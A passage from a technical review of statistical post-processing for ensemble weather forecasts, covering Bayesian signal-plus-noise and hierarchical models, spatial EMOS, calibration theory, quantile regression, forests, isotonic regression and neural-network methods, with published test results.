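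In this example the ensemble mean predicts the real weather better than it predicts a new member from the same model. Its correlation is 0.37 with the observation but only 0.18 with the new member. Forecasters often treat a model's ability to predict its own members as the upper limit of predictability, but this estimate is too low if the model's signal is too weak.

The slope also depends on the number of members. It rises from 1.11 with 20 members to 1.52 with 50, because the average of more members contains less noise. A regression trained on 20-member reforecasts would still use 1.11 for a live 50-member ensemble. The signal-plus-noise model can compute the right slope for either size.

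### The winter North Atlantic Oscillation, 1992–2011

The North Atlantic Oscillation is a variation in the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland, and it strongly influences European winters. Siegert and colleagues applied their model to 20 winters of 24-member reforecasts from GloSea5, the UK Met Office's seasonal system. The correlation between the ensemble mean and the observations was 0.62, but 20 winters are too few to estimate a correlation accurately.

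They chose the priors below, in hectopascals (hPa), and used MCMC to compute the posterior. An inverse gamma distribution is a common prior for a variance because it allows only positive values.

| Parameter | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| μx | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 30 | Mean 23.4, standard deviation 0.6 |
| μy | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 30 | Mean 20.9, standard deviation 1.8 |
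| β | Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.7 | 90% probability between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Signal | σs² inverse gamma, shape 2, scale 25 | σs has mean 4.7, standard deviation 1.5 |
| Observation noise | σε² inverse gamma, shape 3, scale 100 | σε has mean 6.3, standard deviation 1.2 |
| Member noise | ση² inverse gamma, shape 3, scale 100 | ση has mean 8.0, standard deviation 0.3 |

The initial priors were uniform. Uniform priors seem neutral, but these implied that correlations near +1 and −1 were especially likely, and gave a probability of over 60% that the model had the lower signal-to-noise ratio. The final priors imply a correlation of about 0.4, give or take 0.3, and a probability of about 50% that the model has the lower ratio.

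The posterior mean of the correlation was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.68, so the system very probably has skill, but the observed correlation of 0.62 is probably higher than the true one. Even a prior centred on 0.7 gave a posterior that peaked near 0.5. For a different set of 20 winters, the 95% interval for the measured correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.79, so a skilful system could easily appear to have no skill over that period.

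The signal-to-noise ratio is βσs/ση for the forecasts (with β positive) and σs/σε for the observations. The probability that the forecasts had the lower ratio was over 99%, but it fell to about 85% under the most pessimistic prior for the correlation.

Another reason for caution comes from a test in which Siegert and colleagues replaced the observations with one of the ensemble members, which should have the same signal-to-noise ratio as the others. The analysis still gave a probability of about 85% that the other members had a lower ratio than the one used as observations. With only one replacement, this could have happened by chance, but they considered it a sign that the model might not be flexible enough. The members may not have been exchangeable, because they started from different dates.

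The Bayesian method gave more cautious forecasts than ordinary regression on the ensemble mean. Each winter was forecast using data from the other 19. The regression multiplied the ensemble mean's departure from normal by about 2.2, and the Bayesian method by about 1.3. The Bayesian predictive distributions were also wider, with an average standard deviation of 7.5 hPa compared with 6.6 hPa for the regression, partly because they account for uncertainty in the parameters.

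The average base-2 logarithmic score was 5.46 for climatology, 5.24 for regression and 5.02 for the Bayesian forecasts. Regression gave the observed value a higher density than the Bayesian forecasts did in most winters, but the Bayesian forecasts did better on average because they handled unusual winters better. The averages had standard errors of 0.4 to 0.6, so 20 winters provide only weak evidence for this ranking.

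### A gamma-normal model for several ensembles

The signal-plus-noise model gives every forecast the same variance, so it ignores changes in the ensemble's spread. Courbariaux, Barbillon and colleagues (2019), in *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model*, let the variance change from day to day and include ensembles from several centres. For member k of ensemble e on day t,

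xₑₖₜ = aₑ + bₑzₜ + cₑεₑₖₜ

yₜ = a₀ + zₜ + ε₀ₜ

Here zₜ is the signal shared by the observation and all the ensembles. On day t each noise term has variance ωₜ², the signal has variance λωₜ², and 1/ωₜ² follows a gamma distribution with shape α. Each extra ensemble adds only three parameters: aₑ and bₑ for its biases and cₑ for its spread.

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti justifies this structure. If an unlimited sequence of members is exchangeable, the members behave like independent draws from a distribution that depends on some shared unknown quantity, which here consists of zₜ and ωₜ². Normal distributions and a zₜ shared by different ensembles are further assumptions that do not follow from the theorem.

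The predictive distribution is a Student t with 2α + K degrees of freedom, where K is the total number of members. It is centred on a weighted combination of the ensemble means, and its width depends on the spread of the members. With 90 members it is almost normal. An EM algorithm finds maximum-likelihood estimates of the parameters, so this is a plug-in forecast, although each day's calculation uses Bayes' theorem.

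Courbariaux and colleagues applied the model to five river basins in Quebec, using 20 Canadian, 20 American and 50 European ensemble members. They fitted it to data from 2013 and tested it on data from 2014. When they corrected only the Canadian ensemble's maximum temperatures, the model had a slightly lower CRPS than EMOS in four of the five basins. Correcting all three ensembles together reduced the CRPS by at least 0.5 °C compared with a single raw ensemble, though part of this gain came from having more ensembles.

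In the Toulnustouc basin, corrected one- and two-day temperature forecasts were worse than the three raw ensembles pooled together, probably because the winter of 2014 was much colder than that of 2013, the only training year. A version of the method for rainfall, which censors a transformed normal distribution at zero, improved calibration but hardly changed the CRPS in the Manic 2 basin. For nine-day rainfall totals, it improved on the pooled raw ensembles in only three of the five basins.

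A member's weight is proportional to bₑ/cₑ², so if two ensembles have the same b but one has half the spread, each member of the ensemble with the smaller spread gets four times the weight. This is right if a small spread means small errors. But the members of an ensemble also share errors from their common model, and the equations have no term for errors that affect only one ensemble. An overconfident ensemble can therefore get too much weight.

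### What joint modelling gains and risks compared with regression

A regression only has to describe how observations vary for a given forecast, but a joint model must also describe how the forecasts vary. This lets it use observations that have no matching forecast, adapt to a different number of ensemble members, and estimate quantities such as the signal-to-noise ratio. If its description of the forecasts is wrong, however, the correction can be wrong even when a simple regression would have worked.

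Hamill (2008), in *Evaluation of the “Bayesian Processor of Forecasts” Algorithm Using GFS Surface-Temperature Reforecasts*, measured the benefits and risks of the Bayesian method. In simulations with normally distributed data and an accurately known climatology, the method always beat regression, by a large margin when there were few training cases or the forecasts had little skill. Son, Hou and Toth (2008), in *An assessment of a Bayesian bias estimator*, reached a similar conclusion using simulated data in which errors persisted from day to day.

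The results with real forecasts were different. Hamill used the version of the processor from *Probabilistic Forecasts from the National Digital Forecast Database* (Krzysztofowicz and Evans, 2008), with a different family of distributions, to predict temperatures at North American stations in autumn 2005. With 30 days of training data, the processor did worse than EMOS at all lead times and worse than climatology from about day four.

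One cause was that the method transformed forecasts and observations separately. For a one-day forecast on 24 October, a few warm forecasts in the 30-day sample made the transformation of the forecasts very different from that of the observations. The original data lay close to a straight line, but the transformed data did not, and the predictive distribution peaked near 242 K (−31 °C). Using the same transformation for both improved the forecasts by about as much as shortening the lead time by a day.

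The other cause was the prior, because autumn 2005 was more than 2 °C warmer than the 1980–2004 average at many stations. In the temperature example at the start of this section, the prior has a weight of 0.2, so a prior that is 2 °C too cold makes the corrected forecast 0.4 °C too cold. With an error variance of 64, the prior's weight is 0.8 and the corrected forecast is 1.6 °C too cold. A wrong prior therefore does the most harm at long lead times, when a good prior also helps most. In a warming climate, a prior from past decades will tend to be too cold unless the forecaster adjusts it for the trend.

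The test covers one unusual season, so it probably exaggerates the harm in a typical year. EMOS also had an advantage because it was fitted by minimizing the CRPS, the score used in the comparison. With 26 years of reforecasts for training, the processor with matching transformations performed as well as EMOS but no better. The long record of observations therefore matters most when a model has few past forecasts, and even then it helps only if the old observations still represent the present climate.

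## Giving the correction's parameters a prior

A prior can describe the correction's parameters as well as the weather, which matters most when the archive is short. Suppose a station has only five past forecasts. They were 1.5 °C too warm on average, and individual errors vary around the true bias with a variance of 4 °C². A plug-in correction subtracts 1.5 °C and issues a normal distribution with variance 4 °C². But the average of five errors has a sampling variance of 4/5 °C², so the true bias could easily be 0.5 or 2.5 °C.

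Suppose also that biases at similar stations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the forecaster uses this normal distribution as the prior. The formulas for combining normal distributions then give

posterior variance = 1/(1/1 + 5/4) = 0.44

posterior mean = (5 × 1.5/4)/(1/1 + 5/4) = 0.83 °C

The variance of the Bayesian forecast is the error variance plus the uncertainty about the bias, 4 + 0.44 = 4.44. If tomorrow's raw forecast is 20 °C, the plug-in forecast is centred on 18.5 °C and the Bayesian one on 19.2 °C. The chance of exceeding 22 °C is 4% under the plug-in forecast and 9% under the Bayesian one.

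The prior moves the estimated bias towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. The table shows how this effect weakens as the archive grows, if the average error stays at 1.5 °C. The last column gives the share of outcomes that the plug-in forecast's nominal 90% interval would contain over many such archives.

| Past errors | Posterior bias | Posterior variance | Forecast variance | Plug-in coverage |
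|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 °C | 0.44 | 4.44 | 86.7% |
| 20 | 1.25 °C | 0.17 | 4.17 | 89.2% |
| 100 | 1.44 °C | 0.04 | 4.04 | 89.8% |

With n past errors, the average error gets a weight of n/(n + 4), so this prior counts for as much as four observations.

If the prior is right about the stations as a group, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error of the estimated bias from 0.80 to 0.44 with five past errors. But the Bayesian estimate is better only at stations where the true bias is within about 1.7 °C of zero. Where the true bias is 3 °C, shrinkage raises the expected squared error from 0.8 to 2.0.

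### Plug-in forecasts compared with wider ones

Forecasters can allow for parameter uncertainty without an informative prior. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, tested how much this helps. For an ordinary regression on the ensemble mean, a standard formula replaces the plug-in normal distribution with a Student t distribution. It has the same centre and n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of training cases, and its squared scale is

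ĉ² [1 + 1/n + (f − f̄)²/Σ(fₜ − f̄)²]

Here ĉ² is the estimated error variance, f is today's ensemble mean, fₜ are the past ensemble means and f̄ is their average. The last term reflects uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further today's forecast is from the training average. With 20 cases and a forecast one standard deviation from that average, the term in brackets is 1.10. The 90% interval is 11% wider than the plug-in one, and the 99% interval is 17% wider. A Bayesian regression with the standard uninformative prior gives the same distribution, though Siegert and colleagues ran no separate Bayesian forecast.

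No such formula was available for EMOS, so they used a bootstrap:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n training cases, allowing repeats.
2. Fit EMOS to this sample and compute its normal distribution for today.
3. Repeat many times and average the distributions.

The average is wider than the plug-in forecast and has heavier tails, much like a posterior predictive distribution. But the bootstrap uses only the training data, so it can't pull a poor estimate towards the estimates from other stations.

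The clearest gain was in annual temperature forecasts from a Canadian climate model, with 25 years of training data for each forecast. The plug-in 90% intervals contained 81% of observations, and the intervals from the t distribution contained 89%. These figures cover many grid boxes but only 20 forecast years, and neighbouring boxes share much of their weather.

In 8,879 two-day temperature forecasts near New York, the bootstrap improved EMOS even with hundreds of training days. It also shortened the best training window, from 400 days for plug-in forecasts to 50 by the logarithmic score, and from 60 to 50 by the CRPS. Wider tails reduced the penalty for overconfident failures, so the correction no longer needed a long archive to avoid them and could use a short window that followed the seasons. The bootstrap forecasts were slightly too wide, however, and some bias remained.

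The third test used the 20 winters of the North Atlantic Oscillation from the signal-plus-noise study. The bootstrap made the most difference in the winters of 1994, 2005 and 2010, when the observation fell far into the tail of the forecast. In that earlier study, Siegert and colleagues also attributed the Bayesian forecasts' advantage over regression to allowing for parameter uncertainty.

Allowing for parameter uncertainty did not always help. For ECMWF's seasonal forecasts of European temperature, it improved scores in only half of the grid boxes and did not change the average skill. Siegert and colleagues found no case in which it made forecasts worse on average.

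### Priors that let stations share information

The prior in the temperature example came from other stations. A hierarchical model makes this step part of the fit. It has one level for the errors at each station and another for how the stations differ:

error at station s ~ N(bₛ, σ²)

bₛ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here bₛ is the station's bias, μ is the average bias over all stations, and τ is the standard deviation of the biases between stations. With nₛ past errors that average eₛ, the posterior mean of the bias is

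μ + w(eₛ − μ), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/nₛ)

The data from all the stations determine μ and τ. Suppose every station has five independent errors with variance 4, and the station averages have a variance of 1.8. Sampling noise accounts for 4/5 = 0.8 of this, so τ² is about 1.0. If the average bias μ is 0.5 °C, the estimate for a station whose errors average 1.5 °C is 0.5 + (1.0/1.8) × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.06 °C. The estimate for a new station with no past forecasts is 0.5 °C, with a variance of 1.

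This is a compromise between global and local fitting, and the value of τ, estimated from the data, sets the balance. Every station gets the same bias if τ is zero, while each station's estimate is close to its own average if τ is very large. A fully Bayesian version also puts priors on μ and τ, since a few stations aren't enough to estimate them precisely.

The simple model treats stations as exchangeable, so it pulls a mountain station's parameters towards the average of a mostly lowland network. A forecaster can let μ depend on altitude, or use a prior in which nearby stations have more similar parameters than distant ones.

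### Markovian EMOS

*Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* takes the spatial approach, in a method called Markovian EMOS. At location s, with ensemble mean f̄(s), the temperature is

Y(s) = a(s) + b(s) f̄(s) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

The intercept a(s) and slope b(s) vary with location s, while σ² is the same everywhere. The prior for each coefficient is a Gaussian random field, which is a random surface whose values at any set of places have a joint normal distribution. The correlation between the values at two places decreases with distance. So if the forecasts are too warm at several neighbouring stations, the model predicts a warm bias between those stations as well.

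The method has to be refitted every day, and a full covariance matrix for hundreds of stations is slow to work with. The calculation therefore takes several steps:

1. Cover the region with a mesh of triangles, with most corners at stations.
2. Approximate each random field by its values at the corners. In this approximation each value depends directly only on its neighbours, which is the "Markovian" property. Most entries of the matrix that the computer needs are then zero.
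3. Give priors to σ² and to the parameters that control how much each field varies and how quickly its correlation falls with distance.
4. Compute the posterior with the integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA). INLA works out the distribution of the fields for selected values of the few controlling parameters, then averages the results according to how well each value fits the data. This replaces the long random simulations of MCMC with numerical integration.
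5. Draw 100 sets of coefficients from the posterior and average the normal distributions they give:

(1/100) Σᵢ N(aᵢ(s) + bᵢ(s) f̄(s), σᵢ²)

If the data determine the coefficients well, the 100 distributions nearly coincide. If not, their centres differ and the mixture is wider.

The test used 24-hour temperature forecasts for Germany from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, for February 2010 to April 2011. All methods used a 25-day training window, and the scores cover 205,572 cases from 24 March 2010 onwards. The absolute error is calculated from the forecast median.

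| Forecast | Absolute error (°C) | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.81 | 2.50 |
| Global EMOS | 2.49 | 1.79 |
| Local EMOS | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| Markovian EMOS | 1.97 | 1.40 |

Most of the improvement over global EMOS came from letting the coefficients vary between stations, which local EMOS does without a prior. Markovian EMOS lowered the CRPS by only another 1.4%. A Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two series of scores could be due to chance, gave a p-value below 0.01 for the CRPS and 0.42 for the absolute error. The gain therefore came from better-calibrated distributions rather than more accurate central forecasts. The PIT histograms support this, since those of global and local EMOS still showed too little spread and that of Markovian EMOS was the flattest.

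The window length was chosen on the test days and suited Markovian EMOS best, but local EMOS gained very little from a longer one. More importantly, all three corrections ignored the ensemble's spread, so the results give little evidence of whether the Bayesian version would improve on EMOS with a variance that changes from day to day.

Markovian EMOS can also make forecasts for locations between stations, where local EMOS has no coefficients. The test did not measure this ability, because it scored forecasts only at stations that also supplied training data.

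### Wind gusts at places without stations

Ertz and Friederichs (2025) later tested this kind of prediction at 109 German stations, withholding each in turn. *Post-processing of wind gusts from COSMO-REA6* corrects a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) instead of an ensemble forecast, but they note that the same model could use an ensemble mean as a predictor.

The quantity they modelled, y, is the day's strongest afternoon gust minus the mean wind in the reanalysis. It follows a Gumbel distribution, the member of the GEV family with shape zero:

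P(gust excess ≤ y) = exp{−exp[−(y − μ)/ς]}

The location μ depends on the reanalysis's maximum wind, its mean wind and the height difference between station and model. The logarithm of the scale ς depends on the two wind speeds. Two coefficients, the intercept of μ and its slope on the mean wind, are random fields. The correlation between their values at two places a distance h apart is

(1 + √3 h/r) exp(−√3 h/r)

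where r is a range that the model estimates. At h = r the correlation is 0.48.

Horizontal distance alone would link a mountaintop closely to the valley below it, where gusts behave differently. Ertz and Friederichs therefore multiplied the height difference by a factor with a prior mean of 100 and included it in the distance. With a factor of 100, a station 10 km away and 500 m higher counts as √(10² + 50²) = 51 km away. This improved calibration at most of the stations where it had been poor.

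Prediction at a new place uses kriging, which applies the formulas for jointly normal variables to the random fields. With a single station nearby, the expected coefficient at the new place is

network mean + correlation × (station's coefficient − network mean)

If the network mean is 4.7, the station's coefficient is 5.7 and the correlation is 0.8, the expected coefficient is 5.5. Its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the field's variance. Far from every station, the expected coefficient approaches the network mean and its variance approaches the field's full variance. The model repeats this calculation for 1,000 MCMC draws of the parameters and then simulates 10,000 gusts, so the forecast includes the uncertainty from interpolation.

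Ertz and Friederichs fitted the model to the warm seasons of odd years from 2001 to 2018 and tested it on those of even years. They compared it with a model that uses the same coefficients everywhere and with one fitted to each station's own data. The table gives median quantile scores over the stations, from their preprint. For the 99th percentile, the score is the difference between the gust and the forecast percentile, multiplied by 0.99 if the gust is higher and by 0.01 if it is lower.

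| Forecast percentile | Local climatology | Constant coefficients | Spatial model | Fitted at the station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 1.105 | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.597 |
| 95th | 0.414 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| 99th | 0.120 | 0.084 | 0.0805 | 0.077 |
| 99.9th | 0.0163 | 0.0127 | 0.0121 | 0.0120 |

The median improvement over constant coefficients was 2–5%, depending on the percentile. The spatial model closed about an eighth of the gap between constant coefficients and a local fit at the 75th percentile, and about half of it at the 99th. For the probabilities of gusts above 14 and 18 m/s, the median improvement was around 2%, and the improvement was close to zero at many stations. Neither model had significant skill over climatology for gusts above 33 m/s.

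The spatial model did worse than constant coefficients where gusts change rapidly over short distances, because the neighbouring stations were misleading there. Its quantile forecasts were generally less well calibrated, but it scored better overall because it had higher resolution. In Garmisch-Partenkirchen, a mountain town with the weakest gusts of all the stations, even the local fit had no skill over climatology. The reanalysis winds contained too little information about the gusts there for any prior to make up for it.

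### Bayesian and frequentist standards

A frequentist wants a 90% interval to contain 90% of outcomes whatever the true bias is. A Bayesian 90% interval contains 90% on average over the biases that the prior describes, if the prior and the model are right. In the first temperature example, with five past errors, the Bayesian interval contains 91% of outcomes at stations with no bias and 84% at stations with a bias of 3 °C. Anyone can check the average by pooling a network's stations, but a user at a station with a large bias may care more about the coverage there.

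Some priors meet both standards. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, a prior proportional to 1/σ gives intervals with exactly the right coverage, whatever the true mean and σ. The ten-day example at the beginning used this prior. Jeffreys' prior, another common default, is proportional to 1/σ² here, and its 90% interval from ten days of data would contain about 88% of outcomes.

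Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, study priors chosen for this purpose, which they call calibrating priors. In regular models, the gap between Bayesian probabilities and frequencies shrinks in proportion to 1/n for any smooth prior. With several parameters, often no prior removes the 1/n term at every probability level. Sweeting and Jewson then choose the prior that makes the remaining gap smallest overall. This prior usually depends on the data, in which case it no longer expresses what the forecaster believed beforehand. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, apply the idea to weather extremes.

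A Bayesian might hope that following the rules of probability is enough to ensure calibration. In 1982 a theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* showed in what sense this is true. Each day a forecaster states a probability pᵢ for an event such as rain, given everything known so far, including past outcomes. The forecaster is coherent, which means that the probabilities all come from one joint distribution and no set of bets at these odds is certain to lose. Let Yᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if not. Choose days by any rule that uses only information available when the forecast is made, such as "days with a forecast near 30%". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must believe with probability one that

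average of Yᵢ − average of pᵢ → 0

Under the forecaster's own distribution, each gap Yᵢ − pᵢ has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand, so the gaps are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so their average over k selected days has a variance of at most 1/(4k). Dawid proves the stronger result that this average converges to zero with probability one.

The theorem requires feedback about past outcomes, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) emphasize in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. Without it, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. The outcome of a ten-day forecast isn't known until ten days later, but the theorem still covers these forecasts because it applies separately to each series of forecasts made ten days apart.

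The probability of one in the theorem is the forecaster's own, so it doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match the weather. In a published reply to Dawid, Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and stay dry on all even-numbered ones, a belief that is coherent but will soon prove wrong.

Dawid shows that the forecasts will in fact be calibrated if the model includes the true distribution, the data can identify it and the prior does not exclude it. If the model is wrong, they may not be. For example, a forecaster might assume that each day's rain is independent of the previous day's, when rain follows 60% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. It then rains on a third of days, and as data accumulate the forecast settles at 33% and the forecaster becomes more certain of it, although it is right only on average and is far too low after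 a wet day.

If a post-processing model fixes the error variance at 4 when it is really 9, the posterior for the bias narrows as the archive grows, but the nominal 90% intervals will never contain more than about 73% of outcomes. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that posteriors built from a model's simulated future data can similarly concentrate on the right value and still misstate the uncertainty around it, and that estimates of tail quantiles are especially sensitive to errors in the model.

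Dawid points out that recalibration, the obvious remedy, is incoherent for a forecaster who gets feedback. If it has rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, recalibrating means replacing the next 30% forecast with 20%, but that 30% already takes the record into account. He doubted that any coherent distribution could correct itself against every possible check, and Oakes (1985) proved that none exists.

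This is a serious problem for a theory of rational belief but a minor one for a weather service. Dawid called the dilemma harmless for a statistical system that people use only while it seems to work. A posterior predictive distribution is the output of such a system, so forecasters can test Bayesian corrections with PIT histograms and coverage, just as they test EMOS, and a failure is a reason to change the model. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) likewise distinguishes agreement with observed frequencies from consistency under the forecaster's own distribution.

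### Choosing a prior and paying for it

A prior matters less as data accumulate, but even a long archive can contain little information about a particular parameter. After 100 independent days, the average bias at a station may be clear while the coefficient on the ensemble's spread is still uncertain, and the archive may include only one or two severe storms. Errors that persist from day to day also reduce the information. If five days of forecasts provide as much information as one independent case, 100 days provide only as much as 20 independent cases.

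Ertz and Friederichs had so much data that their priors had little effect. They centred the priors for the average coefficients on a fit to all the stations. This uses the same data twice, but with so much data it probably did little harm. With a short archive, forecasters should vary the prior and see whether the forecasts change. They should do this even if the prior is flat, as the uniform priors in the North Atlantic Oscillation study showed.

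The amount of computation depends mainly on the model. For ordinary regression, the t distribution requires almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to issue the plug-in forecast. The bootstrap for the New York forecasts required 50 fits instead of one, and using more than 50 brought very little further improvement. INLA made daily refitting practical for a network of about 500 stations. MCMC is more flexible but slower. Bayesian neural networks have far more parameters, so approximations are unavoidable.

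Spatial models also require a lot of computation when they have to cover a grid. Ertz and Friederichs had to simulate a German grid of 121 by 161 cells in strips of five rows, each conditional on the one before, because kriging all the cells at once would require inverting a very large matrix. They also limited the model to two spatially varying coefficients. Adding a third increased the computation without improving the scores.

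## Quantile, neural-network and conformal methods

EMOS uses a predictive distribution from a family chosen in advance, with parameters that are linear functions of the ensemble. Quantile regression, forests and isotonic regression need no fixed family. Most neural networks keep the fixed family but replace the linear functions with flexible functions of many predictors. Conformal prediction assumes neither a family nor linearity, and adjusts prediction intervals according to how often past intervals failed to contain the observation.

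### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates chosen quantiles of the future value directly. It minimizes the pinball loss, which is the quantile score from the wind gust comparison above. For level τ, forecast quantile q and observation y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

Raising q by a small amount δ lowers the pinball loss by τδ on days when the observation is above q and increases it by (1 − τ)δ on days when it is below. The average loss is therefore smallest when a share τ of the observations lies below q, which makes q the τ quantile. Averaged over all levels τ, the pinball loss is half the CRPS.

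In the simplest version, each quantile is a straight-line function of the ensemble mean, with its own intercept and slope. Because the lines are fitted separately, they can cross, which puts a higher quantile below a lower one. Suppose the fitted 80th percentile of wind speed is 1 + 1.2x and the 90th is 4 + 0.9x, where x is the ensemble mean in m/s. The lines cross at 10 m/s, and at 15 m/s the 80th percentile is 19 m/s but the 90th is only 17.5 m/s. Vannitsem and colleagues mention two remedies, constraining the fit or putting the quantiles back in order afterwards.

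Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared constrained quantile regression with EMOS on wind speed forecasts for 9,246 stations around the world. They fitted 50 quantiles of the logarithm of wind speed, each as the sum of three smooth functions, one for each of the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. EMOS with a truncated normal distribution did better on most measures, especially at short lead times. The data covered only July to November 2025, because ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble had just become operational. This made the test hard for quantile regression, since fitting 50 flexible quantiles takes more data than fitting the four coefficients of EMOS. Kocsis and Baran note that methods that don't assume a fixed family of distributions often do better elsewhere, for example in a recent comparison of solar power forecasts.

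### Forests and isotonic regression

A quantile regression forest, which Taillardat and colleagues introduced to post-processing in 2016, bases its forecast on past days that resemble today. It consists of many decision trees. Each tree splits the training days in two by a threshold on one predictor, such as an ensemble mean above 15 °C, choosing the split that makes the observations within each group as similar as possible. It splits the groups again, perhaps by cloud cover, until they are small. Today's predictors place it in one final group in each tree. If that group holds 20 past days and three exceeded 25 °C, the tree gives a 15% chance of exceeding 25 °C. The forest averages the trees' predicted distributions. Each tree uses a random part of the data and considers random subsets of the predictors, so the trees make different errors.

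The method assumes that days in the same group have roughly the same distribution of outcomes. It can use many predictors without a formula for their effects, but it cannot forecast a value outside the range of its training observations.

Isotonic distributional regression, by Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2021), assumes only that the chance of exceeding any threshold never falls as the forecast rises. Suppose past forecasts of 10, 12, 14 and 16 °C were followed by 11, 15, 13 and 17 °C. Only the first and third outcomes were at or below 14 °C, so the raw frequencies of staying within that threshold are 1, 0, 1 and 0. These should never increase as the forecast rises, so the method averages the two that are out of order and gets 1, ½, ½ and 0. Repeating this for every threshold gives forecasts of 12 and 14 °C the same distribution, with a 50% chance each of 13 and 15 °C.

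The method's distributions fit the training data at least as well as any others that respect the ordering, as measured by the CRPS and many other proper scores. The method also needs almost no tuning, which makes it a convenient benchmark. But in the example, when the forecast is 10 °C, it assigns a 100% probability to 11 °C because it has only one past case to use. Averaging fits to random halves of the data reduces this overconfidence. For ensembles, one version of the method sorts the members of each forecast and treats one forecast as higher than another only if each of its members is at least as high as the member of the same rank in the other. Many pairs of ensembles then cannot be ordered, so they put no constraint on each other.

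### Neural networks that output a distribution

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, kept the normal distribution of EMOS but let a neural network calculate its mean and standard deviation. The network has one hidden layer. Each node in this layer computes a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero:

h = max(0, b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)

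The mean and standard deviation are weighted sums of the hidden nodes. Because each node is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, the network can represent a bias that appears only under certain conditions, such as clear skies at high stations. The fitting algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average CRPS and stops early to avoid overfitting.

Rasp and Lerch used one network for all stations, so its inputs had to identify the station. They gave each station two numbers, called an embedding, which enter the network alongside the weather predictors. Training fits these numbers together with the network's weights. The network can then treat stations differently while still pooling their data, the same compromise that hierarchical models reach with a prior.

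They tested the method on 48-hour temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at 499 German stations in 2016. The full set of predictors included forecasts of cloud, wind, radiation and soil moisture, along with each station's position and height. The table shows the average CRPS in °C.

| Method | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Global EMOS | 1.01 | 1.00 |
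| Local EMOS | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Local EMOS with boosting | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Network without hidden layer, temperature and embeddings only | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Network with hidden layer, all predictors, no embeddings | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Network with hidden layer, all predictors and embeddings | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Boosting can add predictors to EMOS without overfitting. It starts with every coefficient at zero, changes only the most useful one at each step, and stops before most predictors have entered. With nine years of data, boosted EMOS came within 3% of the best network, so most of the network's advantage over ordinary EMOS came from the extra predictors rather than its nonlinear formulas. When temperature was the only forecast variable, adding a hidden layer did not help.

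Rasp and Lerch's full network was the best method at 73.5% of stations. Local methods tended to do better on the coast and offshore, where errors are specific to the site. They measured each predictor's importance by shuffling its values between cases and recording how much the CRPS rose. The ensemble's temperature spread mattered little, since its correlation with the size of the errors was only 0.15.

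*Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* compared three kinds of network output. The first was the parameters of a truncated logistic distribution. The second was a histogram with 20 fixed bins, for which the network supplied the probabilities. The third was a whole quantile function, built from Bernstein polynomials:

Q(τ) = Σₗ αₗ C(d, l) τˡ(1 − τ)ᵈ⁻ˡ, with l running from 0 to d

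C(d, l) is the number of ways to choose l items from d, and d was 12. If the coefficients α₀, α₁, … never decrease, Q never decreases either, so quantiles cannot cross. The network ensures this by outputting the steps between coefficients and keeping them positive.

The study used a 20-member German ensemble at 175 stations, with data from 2010–2015 for training and 2016 for testing. The range of a calibrated 20-member ensemble would contain 90.5% of observations, so the table gives the coverage and average width of 90.5% intervals.

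| Method | Predictors besides gusts | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage | Width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | no | 1.33 | 47.9% | 2.9 |
| EMOS | no | 0.95 | 92.5% | 5.9 |
| Isotonic regression | no | 0.98 | 84.0% | 4.7 |
| EMOS with boosting | yes | 0.88 | 91.0% | 5.2 |
| Quantile regression forest | yes | 0.87 | 91.4% | 5.4 |
| Network, distribution parameters | yes | 0.84 | 91.5% | 5.1 |
| Network, quantile function | yes | 0.84 | 90.4% | 4.9 |
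| Network, histogram | yes | 0.86 | 90.2% | 5.1 |

Again, the extra predictors made the largest difference. Boosting lowered the CRPS of EMOS by 0.07 m/s, and the best networks lowered it by another 0.04 m/s. The quantile function did no better than the truncated logistic distribution, so dropping the fixed distribution family did not improve the CRPS here. A network was the best method at 162 of the 175 stations. Isotonic regression was overconfident even after averaging 100 fits, probably because it used each station's data separately.

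### Networks at stations without observations

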